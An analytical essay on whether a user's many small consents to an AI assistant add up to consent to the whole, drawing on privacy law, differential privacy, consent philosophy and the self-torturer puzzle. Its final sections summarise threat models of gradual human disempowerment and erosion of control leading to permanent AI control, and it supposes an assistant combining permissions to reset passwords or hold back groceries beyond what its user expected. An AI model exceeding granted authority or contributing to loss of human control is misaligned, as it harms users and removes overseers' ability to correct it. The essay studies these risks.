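In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court avoided the counting problem. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a warrant requiring Google to disclose which phones had been within 150 metres. They narrowed 19 users down to nine, got two hours of movements for each, and then asked for three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that obtaining two hours of location data was not a search because the data reveal too little about a person.

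The majority disagreed, reasoning that two hours are enough to show a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer, and that the Fourth Amendment applies even before an intrusion has gone too far. It also said a threshold would create puzzles, such as whether an officer who could get six hours without Fourth Amendment limits could ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. The Court left the lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid.

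Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* describes the ruling as a modest extension of *Carpenter* that removes its time limit. The law firm Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the ruling may end the mosaic theory in practice, since courts have little need to ask how much location data is too much when two hours are enough. That seems right about counting hours, at least for phone locations, but the total amount of data still played some part in the majority's reasoning. Because Google's service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, day and night, and the police could choose any two hours, the majority considered how much data the police could reach as well as how much they took.

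The same distinction is useful for delegation. An assistant that has paid only two bills may have the authority to pay all of them, so a list of what it has done this month would understate what Dana has handed over.

Protecting every piece, starting with the first, means that someone has to check each one. TeachPrivacy (2026), Solove's blog, cites a study in which reviewers eventually approved 98% of warrant applications, with a median review time of three minutes. Claude Code users approve permission prompts at a similarly high rate. Most of the applications and prompts may have deserved approval, but three minutes is not long to consider one search, let alone how it fits with others.

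The government also argued that Chatrie chose to switch the tracking on, but the U.S. Supreme Court majority was unpersuaded. Google repeatedly prompted users to enable the service and warned Android users that their devices wouldn't "work correctly" without it. The prompt didn't explain how often or how precisely Google would record their location. The majority plainly didn't think that one tap on a prompt amounted to sharing a continuous record of one's movements. The ruling governs access by the police, so it doesn't settle whether these users validly consented to Google's own use of the data.

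### Adding up small losses exactly

In one field, people can count small privacy losses exactly. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. Suppose Dana's employer wants to publish the average number of sick days its staff took. Software first adds enough random noise to the average that the published figure would have been nearly as likely without Dana's record in the data.

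The number ε (epsilon) sets how near "nearly" must be. Let M be the noisy procedure, and let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ only in one person's record. M meets the standard if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

where e is about 2.718. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^0.1 is about 1.1, so no result can be more than about 1.1 times as likely with Dana's record as without it. Anyone who sees the published figure learns very little about her.

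The employer then publishes a second statistic, with fresh noise and the same ε. The two results together can be at most e^0.1 × e^0.1 = e^0.2 times as likely with her record as without it. The factors multiply, so the epsilons add, which is called *composition*. After 24 releases at ε = 0.1, the total ε is at most 2.4, so the results together can be up to e^2.4, or about 11, times as likely with her record as without it.

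Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Dana's record is in the data. One release can raise that to about 52.5% at most, while all 24 together can raise it to about 92%. No single release makes much difference, and the last does no more harm than the first.

These are worst cases, and real statistics often reveal less. Other formulas give a total that grows more slowly, if one accepts a tiny chance that the loss exceeds the bound. If that chance is one in a million, a standard formula gives a total of about 27 for 1,000 such releases, compared with 100 by simple addition. For only 24 releases, simple addition gives the lower total, 2.4 compared with about 2.8.

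Because losses add up predictably, an organisation can set a *privacy budget*, a limit on the total loss, fixed in advance. With a budget of ε = 1, Dana's employer can publish ten statistics at 0.1 each and must then stop, although an eleventh would be as harmless by itself as the others. It therefore has to decide which ten are worth publishing. Dana, by contrast, decided on each of her grants on its merits, without limiting the total.

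The size of the budget is a matter of judgement, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. A budget also needs someone who controls all the releases. If Dana's gym publishes statistics about its members too, the losses still add up, but neither organisation is counting the other's. Differential privacy therefore gives a way to add up the losses in Solove's problem, but it doesn't solve the problem of having too many parties.

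### Privacy nicks

Budgets and thresholds work only if the standard stays fixed as the total grows, and some legal scholars doubt that it does. They use the term *privacy nicks*, after "death by a thousand cuts", for uses of technology that expose people a little more but carry little risk of immediate harm, such as doorbell cameras and glasses that can film.

"Privacy Nicks" argues that small intrusions on privacy lower people's expectations of it. American privacy law often asks what privacy people can reasonably expect, and people who meet cameras everywhere come to expect them. Courts and legislators then judge the next device by these lowered expectations, so each intrusion makes the next one easier to accept. The law rarely intervenes, because no single intrusion does enough harm and people appear to have agreed to it. For instance, face recognition in one grocery shop seems tolerable,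 but few people would choose to live with it in every building they enter.

Solove is concerned that information piles up until it becomes harmful, and scholars who write about privacy nicks add the concern that people may no longer object when it does.

They point out that people once found security cameras wildly invasive and now hardly notice them. That fits the theory, but people may also have learned that most cameras did them no harm and changed their minds for good reasons. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could compare people introduced to a system gradually with equally well-informed people introduced to all of it at once. If the first group accepted more, exposure itself would be the likely cause.

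*Chatrie* is some evidence against the gloomier prediction about courts. More than 500 million people had switched on Google's tracking, but the court's majority didn't infer that they had stopped expecting privacy. This fits a rival theory, equilibrium adjustment, that courts strengthen protection when new tools give the police more power. But the adjustment can be very slow. The decision came seven years after the robbery and a year after Google had moved the data from its servers to users' devices.

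Something like this could easily happen to Dana. In January she would have been startled if an assistant had moved three of her meetings, but by December she sees the new times and carries on. If she compares each new grant only with the one before, none will ever look large. Developers could drift in the same way if they start from what most users already put up with when they set the next default. Comparing December with January would show Dana how much has changed, though she might well be pleased with the result.

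### How far the comparison with authority holds

Powers combine much as data do. If Dana's assistant could only read her email, it couldn't ask a company to reset her password. If it could only send email, it could ask but wouldn't see the link that came back. With both permissions, it can reset the password and get into an account she never connected to it. (Many websites take reset requests through a form, in which case the assistant needs browser access rather than permission to send email.) Combining data produces knowledge, but combining permissions produces a new power, which can then combine with others.

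Authority is easier to take back than data. Once companies have copied a fact about Dana, she can't recall it, and nothing she does later will restore the privacy budget already used on her record. But if she withdraws six of her 24 grants, the assistant holds only 18, and the number of pairs that might interact falls from 276 to 153. Accumulation is therefore less worrying for authority than for data, provided that withdrawal works, and Michael and Roesner found that it did not always work. Withdrawing permission to read may also fail to erase what the assistant has already stored.

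The harm also comes about differently. Someone in another country can draw an inference from Dana's data, and she will never know. The authority she gives the assistant mostly does harm when the assistant uses it, which tends to leave traces, such as a payment on her bank statement. A permission the assistant never uses does her no harm unless an attacker takes over the assistant and uses it. Dana is therefore more likely to notice misused authority than misused data, but she could still miss it, since this assistant also sorts the email that would alert her.

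Solove's argument is also weaker for authority than for data. Dana's data is scattered among companies she has never heard of, but most of her grants sit with one assistant, whose maker could list them for her at any time. The maker, at least, therefore has less excuse for her not knowing the total than data brokers have for her not knowing what they hold.

Even a complete list of grants would specify only what the assistant may do, not how capable the system behind it will be. If the maker replaces the underlying model in the autumn, the new model may handle far more of Dana's correspondence under her February permission to send routine replies, even though the wording of that permission hasn't changed. Old Reddit comments similarly became more revealing once language models could read them.

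In differential privacy, the sum of the epsilons is an upper limit on privacy loss, however an observer combines the results. Adding up risk ratings for permissions gives no such limit. Reading email and sending it might each be rated "low risk", but together they can give the assistant access to Dana's other accounts. A budget of 20 low-risk permissions would limit how many she could give, but not what the assistant could do with them.

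## Whether consent to each handover is consent to the total

Dana agreed to each of her 24 grants. To conclude that she agreed to all of them together, we need the *agglomeration principle*: if a person consents to A and consents to B, they consent to A and B together. Applying this principle 23 times combines her 24 small agreements into a single large one.

Consent to each part is often consent to the whole. If Dana lends a neighbour her ladder and then her drill, she can hardly complain that he has both. But suppose a patient agrees to one medicine in March and another in May, and the two are safe separately but dangerous together. A doctor who knew this and kept quiet couldn't defend himself by pointing out that the patient had agreed to both.

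### The case for adding consents together

Dana's assistant has only the 24 permissions she gave it, with no separate permission to run her week. When it moved her flight in December, every step used one of those permissions. If she objects to the outcome, she should be able to name a step she didn't allow, and she can't. By giving each permission, she consented to the total, just as someone who furnishes a flat one chair at a time has chosen the furniture, even if they never approved the room as a whole.

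She is also a competent adult who made each choice freely. It would be condescending to tell her that her decisions don't count because there are 24 of them. Discounting them would also make it very hard to delegate anything complicated, since large arrangements tend to grow out of small ones.

Defenders of the principle can add that Dana is still choosing. *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal model for software agents in which consent lasts until someone withdraws it or it expires. In one example, a parent lets a child drive the car and then goes to sleep. The child still has permission, although the parent is no longer thinking about it. By the same reasoning, Dana's February permission to send routine replies still counted as her consent in December, and she could have withdrawn it on any day in between.

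The model also suggests how agglomeration works in software. Each agreement adds an authorisation to a shared set of rules. Before an agent uses something that belongs to another party, it checks whether the set contains an authorisation for that action. The check doesn't cover combinations, so every step of Dana's December rebooking would pass. Apeiron and colleagues didn't design the model to settle whether consents add up, and they haven't yet tested it with users.

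*Consent Searches and Outbuildings* (Welty, 2010) explains that American courts decide what a person has consented to in a police search by asking what a typical reasonable person would have understood from the exchange with the officer. Under a similar test, a reasonable observer who had watched Dana click "allow" 24 times in a year without complaint might well conclude that she was happy for the assistant to run this side of her life.

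### The case against

Keiser (2022), in *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, treats it as uncontroversial that consent has content, and that this content is the act consented to. Dana consented to individual tasks, such as sorting email and paying small bills. None of these consents was about the combination, because nobody had described it to her. Her competence doesn't make up for this, since *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* treats understanding as a requirement separate from competence.

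The philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the most developed version of this argument in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001). She treats consent as a propositional attitude, like belief or hope, which means that a person consents to a situation under a particular description. Such attitudes are "referentially opaque", so a true report of one can become false when the same thing is described differently. Dana may agree that the assistant can answer "routine email" without agreeing that it can answer her sister, even if her sister's latest message was routine. O'Neill concludes that consent doesn't transfer even to closely related propositions, and "An AI may rearrange my week" is quite different from any of the 24 propositions that Dana accepted.

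Having an attitude toward each part of something doesn't always mean having it toward the whole, as belief shows. An author can believe every sentence in her book and still reasonably believe that the book contains a mistake. Suppose that when Dana makes each grant, she is 95% confident that it will never cause her serious trouble. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of the 24 grants ever will is 0.95^24, or about 29%. Even if her confidence in each grant is justified, she shouldn't be confident that all of them will turn out well.

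O'Neill's argument has implausible results if we read it strictly. Nobody can foresee every detail of what they agree to, and a guest Dana invites to dinner may use the bathroom even if Dana never thought about it. *The Scope of Consent*, a philosophical survey of the subject, therefore distinguishes the intentional content of consent from its normative scope, meaning what the consent makes permissible. The total could fall within the scope of Dana's consents even if she never thought about it.

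But an unstated limit on consent has to come from something. For the dinner guest, it comes from a shared understanding of what dinner invitations include, and people don't yet have a comparable understanding of AI assistants. The scope of consent can be uncertain even in much older and simpler cases. Welty reports that an Arizona court held that consent to search a house did not cover the shed behind it, while a Pennsylvania court held that consent to search a residence did cover a storage shed.

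The argument from continuing consent has a similar gap. The sleeping parent's consent persists, but only as consent to the child's driving the car. Dana's consents persist in the same way, so in December she has 24 consents, none of which covers the combination. Apeiron and colleagues treat a change in the agent, action, goal or rules as requiring a new consent, so it is hard to extend the old ones to the combination. Dana's power to withdraw a permission matters, but she decides to leave a permission in place only if she remembers that it exists.

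Keiser distinguishes between mental and behavioural consent. For illustration, she defines mental consent as not being opposed to an act, and behavioural consent as doing something that signals this. When Dana sees her new flight and carries on with her day, she may well not be opposed to the whole arrangement, in which case she consents mentally on these definitions. But she hasn't consented behaviourally, because she has done nothing to signal that she accepts the whole arrangement. The assistant's maker has only her 24 clicks to go on, and each of them signalled consent to something narrower.

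O'Neill's later work is more favorable to the maker. In *Some limits of informed consent*, O'Neill (2003) argues that the better reason to take informed consent seriously is that it assures people that nobody has deceived or coerced them. Nobody deceived or coerced Dana. But a maker who knows that two permissions are risky together, and offers the second without mentioning the first, is in much the same position as the doctor with the two medicines.

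The case against seems right that the agglomeration principle isn't true in general. The principle becomes less reliable the more the grants affect each other. If two grants are unrelated, someone who understands each of them understands practically everything about the pair, so treating consent to each as consent to both leaves out little.

### If every step is worth taking

Defenders can also use the *summation argument* to question whether Dana has any complaint. Let V(n) be the value to her of having n grants instead of none, so that V(0) = 0. The nth grant then adds V(n) − V(n − 1). When we add up the changes from the first grant to the nth, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving V(n). So if each grant is truly worth making given the ones before it, every change is positive and the total is worth having.

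Critics therefore can't concede that every grant was an improvement and still call the result bad. Defenders have to show that each grant was worth making given the ones before it, a question that Dana's prompts never included.

Dana could end up with a bad total without being careless, in any of four ways. Grants can interact, so that two are riskier together than apart, as when the same assistant pays the bills and files the receipts. One more grant can cross a threshold and do far more harm than the last. If Dana only looks at her calendar when she plans her own trips, handing over travel removes her last regular check. Her preferences can also shift, so that each step is an improvement by her standards at the time but leads to a result she would have rejected in January. Finally, she may not know what she is missing, such as a hotel she would have liked better.

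Interactions are the easiest of these to work through with numbers. The following ones are an illustration and don't come from any measurement. Suppose each grant brings a benefit of 10 and costs 1 for every earlier grant it combines with, and that it combines with all of them. With n grants there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so

V(n) = 10n − n(n − 1)/2

| Number of grants | Latest grant, judged alone | What it really adds | Total value |
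|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | +10 | 10 |
| 6 | +10 | +5 | 45 |
| 10 | +10 | +1 | 55 |
| 11 | +10 | 0 | 55 |
| 12 | +10 | −1 | 54 |
| 21 | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| 24 | +10 | −13 | −36 |

The total peaks at 55 with 10 or 11 grants. Dana makes two a month, so the last grant that helps her comes at the end of May, but her total doesn't turn negative until November. If she judges each grant alone, she thinks she has gained 240 by December, but she is 36 worse off than if she had never started.

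In this example she would now gain 13 by withdrawing any one of the 24 handovers, including the email sorting from January, because each now combines with 23 others. That doesn't make January's decision a mistake. A commenter on the blog post *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) raises the same issue about the choice between giving one person an extra year of life and giving a million people an extra minute each. Choosing the extra year a million times could leave everyone worse off, but the commenter asks why this should show that choosing it once is wrong.

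The example is pessimistic, because most pairs of Dana's grants probably don't interact, and some grants make others more useful. The assistant books better trips, for instance, because it can see her calendar. If the average loss per pair is c instead of 1, the last grant adds 10 − 23c and the total is 240 − 276c. If c is below about 0.43, all 24 grants are worth making. If c is above about 0.87, she would be better off with no grants than with all 24. Between those values, she is better off with all 24 than with none, but would do better with fewer. Many real users may be in this middle range, where they have little reason to feel that anything is wrong.

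### Quinn's self-torturer

The summation argument assumes that all of Dana's options fit on one scale of value. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man whose preferences don't fit on one scale. He wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can raise the setting by one and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently lower it. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so the money always seems worth taking. But the high settings are excruciating, and at 1,000 he would gladly give back all $10 million to return to 0.

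He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. These preferences form a cycle, so no V can represent them and the summation argument doesn't apply. If delegation works like this, Dana could reach a total she hates through steps she wouldn't reject, even when each is compared fairly with the one before.

One reply, associated with critics including Arntzenius and McCarthy in *Self torture and group beneficence*, is that such preferences are irrational because other people could exploit them. A trader could charge the man a small fee for each exchange he wants until he is back where he began, with less money. Quinn knew of this criticism and thought that simply telling the man to get better preferences invites bad faith, because he really can't feel any single step and really does mind the pain.

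A more convincing reply, at least for Dana, is that some steps are worse than they seem. The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) describes our interest in avoiding pain as graded, so it can matter that one setting is very slightly worse than another. A companion post adds that extra money is worth less to someone who already has a lot, so a few steps may be worth taking even when a larger number, on average, aren't. The man's situation then looks much like the V(n) example. Only the early steps are worth taking, and he misses the change because he can't feel the harm each step does. Dana's losses are often like this too, since a receipt that the assistant misfiles is gone whether or not she notices.

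According to White (2017), the most common approach is that the man should adopt a reasonable plan at the outset about when to stop and then stick to it. Its supporters have to explain what makes a plan reasonable, and why he shouldn't abandon it when he reaches the chosen setting and one more step looks as harmless as the others did. White considers the approach incomplete in important ways. It is still good practical advice, because a person can set a limit before the temptation arises and get someone else, or some software, to enforce it.

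Dana is better off than the self-torturer in one respect, since she can usually withdraw a grant. But he can compare the settings once a week, as *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) explains, so he knows what setting 1,000 feels like long before he reaches it. Dana had no chance in January to try out the arrangement she would have by December.

### No single grant tips the balance

Tenenbaum and Raffman offer a different solution in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. They point out that many of our projects have no exact moment when they are complete. Someone writing a book can take any one afternoon off without harming the book, but if she takes every afternoon off, she won't write it. Staying in charge of her own life could be a project of this kind for Dana. She can give up many decisions and remain in charge, but not all of them.

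This is close to an ancient puzzle called the *sorites*, after the Greek word for a heap. Adding one grain of sand never turns a non-heap into a heap, so it seems that no number of grains could. Likewise, Dana runs her own affairs when she has made no grants, and one more grant never changes that. It would follow that she still runs them after 24 grants, or after 24,000.

The conclusion is absurd, but an assistant's maker could use the reasoning as an excuse. It could say of any prompt that this particular grant changed nothing important, so there was never an occasion to ask Dana about the total. The same reasoning would excuse someone who stole a beach one grain at a time. A blurred boundary still has clear cases on both sides. If the maker can't identify the exact grant at which it should ask, it can ask at any sensible point in the blurred region.

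In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson objects that if vague projects are only instances of the heap puzzle, they give us no reason to revise the standard theory of rational choice. He argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman fail to show that the self-torturer's case is anything more. If he is right, Dana needs a stopping point rather than a new theory of rationality, and she shouldn't worry that the stopping point is slightly arbitrary.

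The heap puzzle also affects claims about control more than claims about value, because "in charge of her own life" is vague, while even a small loss of value can be definite. In the V(n) example, the twelfth grant makes Dana worse off by exactly 1, though nobody would describe it as the moment she lost control.

### Good totals that nobody agreed to

Suppose now that the interactions do little harm and Dana's 24 grants are worth 200 to her. She is then much better off, but she still hasn't agreed to the total. Similarly, a friend who repaints Dana's kitchen while she is away should have asked her first, even if she loves the colour.

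The fact that Dana would have agreed to the total makes the failure to ask her less serious, but it is no reason to keep failing to ask. The philosopher Enoch defends the moral significance of this kind of *hypothetical consent*, at least in some cases. He begins with an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. Whether she would consent if she could seems to matter. But doctors rely on that guess only because they can't ask her, while the product Dana used all year could have asked her.

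Asking what Dana would have said is more useful for finding grants to which her consent was doubtful. *How not to think about deceptive sex*, a paper on deception and sexual consent, calls a concealed fact a "dealbreaker" if knowing it would have led someone to refuse. The idea can apply even if nobody lied to Dana. Suppose the November travel prompt had listed all the permissions already in force. If she would then have refused, her consent to the travel grant was itself doubtful. If she would still have agreed, that consent stands, and only a decision about the total is missing.

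People differ in what would make them refuse consent. Dana may not mind that the assistant moves meetings, but she may mind very much that it has been writing the apologies she sends her colleagues. A general warning about "increased AI access" wouldn't tell her that, so people need to be told what the assistant can do with all its permissions combined.

### Murky consent

If we treat Dana's consent to the total as complete, she bears all the consequences of a decision she never made. But treating it as absent would make the assistant's ordinary work unauthorised, including the parts she relies on. Solove's *Murky Consent* avoids this choice by arguing that doubtful, or "murky", consent should still give a licence, but only a weak and limited one that courts and regulators can later find invalid.

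In exchange for this licence, the organisation takes on four duties. Solove developed them for personal data and confines his argument to privacy, so applying them to Dana's assistant goes beyond what he claims:

- **Obtain consent appropriately.** The method should get stricter as the risk rises. The November prompt should have demanded more of Dana than the January one, even if the two tasks sounded equally dull, because it added to some twenty earlier grants.
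- **Respect reasonable expectations.** Dana would expect permission to reorder groceries to bring her groceries. She might not expect the assistant to use it to hold them back while she is away.
- **Be loyal.** The assistant must choose the flight that suits her, not the one that pays its maker a commission.
- **Avoid unreasonable risk.** Some combinations, such as access that would let the assistant reset the passwords to her other accounts, might fall outside the licence whatever she has clicked.

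Solove also regards the right to revoke consent as essential, because it guarantees a way out however dubious the original agreement was.

He wants organisations to remain unsure how far their licence extends so that they will be careful. That makes sense for a company deciding whether to use old customer records in a new way, because it can wait for legal advice. But an agent has to decide about the change fee before someone else takes the seat, and the airline needs to know whether it has sold a ticket. A version of his approach for AI agents would probably have to keep bookings and payments valid for outsiders while letting Dana hold the maker responsible afterwards. The contracts described earlier instead make the user answerable for every transaction.

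Levinson and Pozen (2026) show in *Disconsents* that the problem extends well beyond privacy. They argue that American law has come to rely more on consent while the conditions for meaningful consent have eroded, and they describe four responses, including "defining consent down". Murky consent also accepts a lower standard, but it is easier to defend because it reduces what the consent allows. Levinson and Pozen doubt that changing the consent rules alone will usually protect vulnerable people. If Dana's employer required her to use the assistant, for instance, better prompts would help her little, but the duty of loyalty might help a good deal.

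### Agreeing to a ceiling

In January, Dana could instead have agreed to a policy for the whole arrangement. It would let the assistant handle routine matters and spend up to $200 a month in all, but require it to ask before changing more than one meeting because of the same problem. She would then have consented to the limits of the whole arrangement, which largely answers O'Neill's objection. Many philosophers recommend such a plan to the self-torturer, and Dana would have software to make sure she kept to it. Her actual permission limits each bill but not their total, whereas a ceiling of $200 a month would hold the year's spending to $2,400, however many bills arrived.

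Consent to a policy leaves the details open, as most consent does. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, argue that consent can't be fully specific and that more specific consent isn't always ethically better. The public seems to agree to some extent. In an experiment reported in *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs*, people rated the validity of a woman's consent to donate eggs to research on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 6.49 when she had received specific information about the research, 5.79 when the information was broad and 4.87 when she had received none. Broad consent was thus somewhat less convincing but still good enough for most. These opinions don't settle whether such consent is valid. Donating eggs is also a single decision, whereas Dana's policy would go on producing new actions every day.

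Solove discusses an American law that once required video services to get a customer's consent each time they disclosed what that person had watched. After lobbying by Netflix, Congress allowed a single consent to cover all disclosures for two years. The legal scholar William McGeveran objected that people who agree once may forget that they would rather keep some films private. Dana's policy would also need exceptions, and she would probably discover a few of them only when the assistant did something she disliked.

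She would also have trouble choosing the limit. In the V(n) example, the ideal number of grants is 10 or 11, but she couldn't have known that in January. A limit on the number of grants wouldn't prevent two grants from being dangerous in combination, so it makes more sense to limit effects, such as total spending or how many people the assistant may write to in her name.

The ceiling can also creep upwards. Dana may raise it from $200 to $250 for a birthday, then to $300 for a holiday, and find herself agreeing to small steps again. In Yan's experiment, people who had told an agent to ask first still approved most of its overreach when it asked. So the assistant shouldn't offer to raise the limit while a purchase is waiting. Dana should make that decision separately, with January's figure shown next to the new one.

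### Asking again when the total matters

Dana might reasonably refuse to write a policy for a product she has just installed. She could keep making grants one at a time, on the understanding that the maker must ask her about the total once it becomes *material*, meaning large or risky enough that knowing about it could change her mind. The maker would have to show her every grant in force, explain what they allow together, and let her accept, reject or change the arrangement.

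There is some reason to think people would engage with such a question. Claude Code users approve nearly every prompt about a single action, but they reject plans for whole pieces of work far more often. Often they only want changes to the plan, which is also what Dana would need to ask for.

The maker has to decide when to ask for new consent, and the heap puzzle means no answer will be perfect. Apeiron and colleagues' conditions for new consent suggest some workable triggers. If a change of agent requires new consent, then replacing the model behind the assistant arguably does too. Another sensible trigger is any grant that lets the assistant both take an action and control the messages that would reveal a mistake. Dana reaches this point in August, when the assistant that already sorts her email starts paying her bills.

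August would also be a much better time to ask her than December. By December, refusing would mean spending a tedious weekend sorting out her bills, and she might say yes more to avoid that than because of any view about AI.

But Dana knows far more in December than she did in January. Chwang, a philosopher who defends consent given after the event, suggests that a person's attitude should perhaps count for more when they are better informed. He admits that selective memory can distort a later judgement, but wishful thinking can distort an earlier one just as easily. If Dana sees the complete list, remembers the misfiled receipts as well as the pleasant trips, and approves, that is strong evidence that she consents from then on. It is more doubtful that her approval also covers the previous months, especially if living with the assistant changed her standards.

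She may ignore the question. If nothing changes when she does, the maker has only given her another notice to dismiss. But if ignoring it suspends all the assistant's permissions, her bills go unpaid. A reasonable compromise would be for the assistant to continue its existing tasks but accept no new permissions until she answers.

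## When the handovers of many people add up

Even if Dana had understood and approved everything her assistant could do, she would have consented only for herself. Many other people and organisations are making similar choices, and some effects appear only when enough of them choose the same way.

### Kahn's railway

The passenger railway was once the only reliable way in or out of Ithaca, New York, in bad weather. In good weather, many travellers flew, drove or took the bus. The railway earned too little from those who still took the train, and it eventually ended its passenger service. In a 1966 essay, the economist Alfred Kahn used this episode to explain what he called the *tyranny of small decisions*, in which many small choices together produce a large result that the people making them didn't want.

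The travellers decided about one trip at a time, and no single ticket could save or end the service. The railway had to decide whether to keep running passenger trains at all. It based that decision on revenue, which reflected how often people took the train but not how much they valued being able to take it in a snowstorm. Kahn proposed asking each person how much they would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service available. He thought he would have pledged more than he spent on fares. If others would have too, the townspeople lost a service they would have paid to keep, because nobody had offered them that choice.

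Delegation to AI could remove services in the same way. Suppose a bank with 100,000 customers spends $800,000 a year on a telephone line staffed by people. Each customer would pay $10 a year to keep the line for emergencies, or $1 million in all. But as customers let AI assistants do their banking, they mostly stop calling, and the bank closes the line because it can measure how often people call but not how much they value being able to. Every customer may be happy with their assistant and still miss the line. This kind of loss is avoidable, since the bank could have sold $10 subscriptions, but someone has to think of that before the staff have left.

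### Parfit's harmless torturers

A passenger who stays away costs the railway one fare, which is small but easy to count. In other cases, the effect of each act is too small for anyone to notice. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined such a case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers have one victim each, and each torturer presses a button a thousand times. No single press makes a noticeable difference to the pain, but by the end every victim is in agony. Then each torturer instead presses the button once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but now no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

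Parfit concluded that the torturers still act wrongly, because an act can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. Quinn's self-torturer faces a similar series of imperceptible steps, but he takes every step and bears all the pain himself.

A firm that lets an AI handle one more kind of complaint could likewise point out that this makes no noticeable difference to people's control over their society. If Parfit is right, that isn't a complete defence, but it doesn't follow that the firm has done anything wrong. The torturers achieve nothing good and know that their button presses together cause severe pain, whereas delegation has benefits and people disagree about whether its combined effect is harmful. To apply Parfit's conclusion to AI, we would first need an argument that this effect is bad.

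### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin their argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* with the claim that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they have needed people in order to function. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. People also influence them without trying, because an institution that needs people's work has to keep them alive, reasonably skilled and willing to cooperate. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

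About 60% of American economic output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Firms pay workers because they need them, workers spend their wages on things they want, and so firms make those things. If AI did most of the work, workers would no longer receive that money as wages, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want.

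Governments depend on people in a similar way. They need citizens productive enough to tax, and they need soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a *rentier state*, which gets its income from oil or similar sources and can be less attentive to its citizens. Culture had a safeguard too, since ideologies that ruined their own communities tended to disappear with them. Such an ideology might last longer if AI systems could keep spreading it.

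Each time an institution replaces a person with an AI, it needs people slightly less. A tax office that automates one form still depends on its staff, and it probably had good reasons for the change. But many such changes can add up to substantial control by AI, even if nobody intends that result and no AI seeks power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy institution to correct an unhealthy one only moves the problem. For example, if wages collapsed, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living just as the state stopped depending on them for revenue. Companies that profit from replacing workers could also spend some of the profit on lobbying against the tax.

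The paper describes two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people are richer than today but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the worse one, people can no longer afford necessities such as land and energy because AI systems outbid them. The paper's most speculative claim is that this could plausibly end in human extinction.

The argument depends heavily on how much of people's influence comes from being needed. Retired people do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend a great deal on them. Norway has earned a fortune from oil and remained a democracy. Defenders of the argument can fairly answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and that Norway was already democratic when it found the oil. But this answer also suggests that good institutions can outlast the conditions that helped produce them, at least for some decades. If so, much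 may depend on which institutions a country has before AI takes over most of the work.

### When handing over becomes permanent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a similar process, called erosion of control, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security. In their account, AI systems start with emails and administrative tasks, then supervise departments, and later run supply chains too large for any person to manage. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take the work back. Switching the systems off becomes like switching off the power grid, which is possible in principle but ruinously expensive. In the last part, headed "Cession of Authority", they add that a country that removed AI from its military would be weaker than its rivals, and conclude that people lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which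 saves time or money.

This account describes a possible future and offers little evidence that events will go that way. Its main contribution is explaining how people could keep the right to switch the systems off but lose any realistic chance to use it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are stricter about what counts as a catastrophe. They describe a pathway in which people first transfer important decisions to AI, then lose meaningful influence, and finally lose every realistic way of regaining it. Each step needs its own evidence, and only the last makes the disempowerment permanent. Heavy dependence on AI, or even a long period without control, doesn't by itself count as a catastrophe.

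They use two quantities to keep these claims apart. H(t) describes how much effective influence people have at time t, on a scale from 0 to 1. Q is a forecast, the probability that people avoid permanently losing that influence, given that a hazardous process has begun.

Two cities might both let AI make nearly all their planning decisions. One might keep a few trained planners, its own records and the right to change suppliers, while the other has dismissed its planners and has records that only the supplier can read. H would be low in both cities, but Q would be much lower in the second. Sienicki and Sienicki provide no calibrated scale for either quantity, so people can use the notation to clarify a disagreement but not to settle it.

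Their condition also means that people need to protect working ways to challenge an AI's decisions, change its objectives and replace it, but don't need to supervise every action it takes.

### People who never agreed

When Dana lets her assistant move meetings, she can give up only her own claim to be asked first, not her colleagues'. They find their afternoons rearranged and receive apologies she may not have written. So even if the agglomeration principle were true and her 24 consents added up to consent to everything she handed over, her colleagues wouldn't have agreed to anything.

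Other effects reach people who have no dealings with her. The ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to the marshes on the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts, almost half of which disappeared between 1950 and 1970 as people converted hundreds of small tracts to other uses. Everyone involved in each conversion may have agreed to it, but people who had no part in any of them lost the marshes too. Odum thought these people might well have supported preserving the marshes if asked. Similarly, if AI takes over beginners' work in some profession, a school-leaver who has never used an AI assistant may have nowhere to start.

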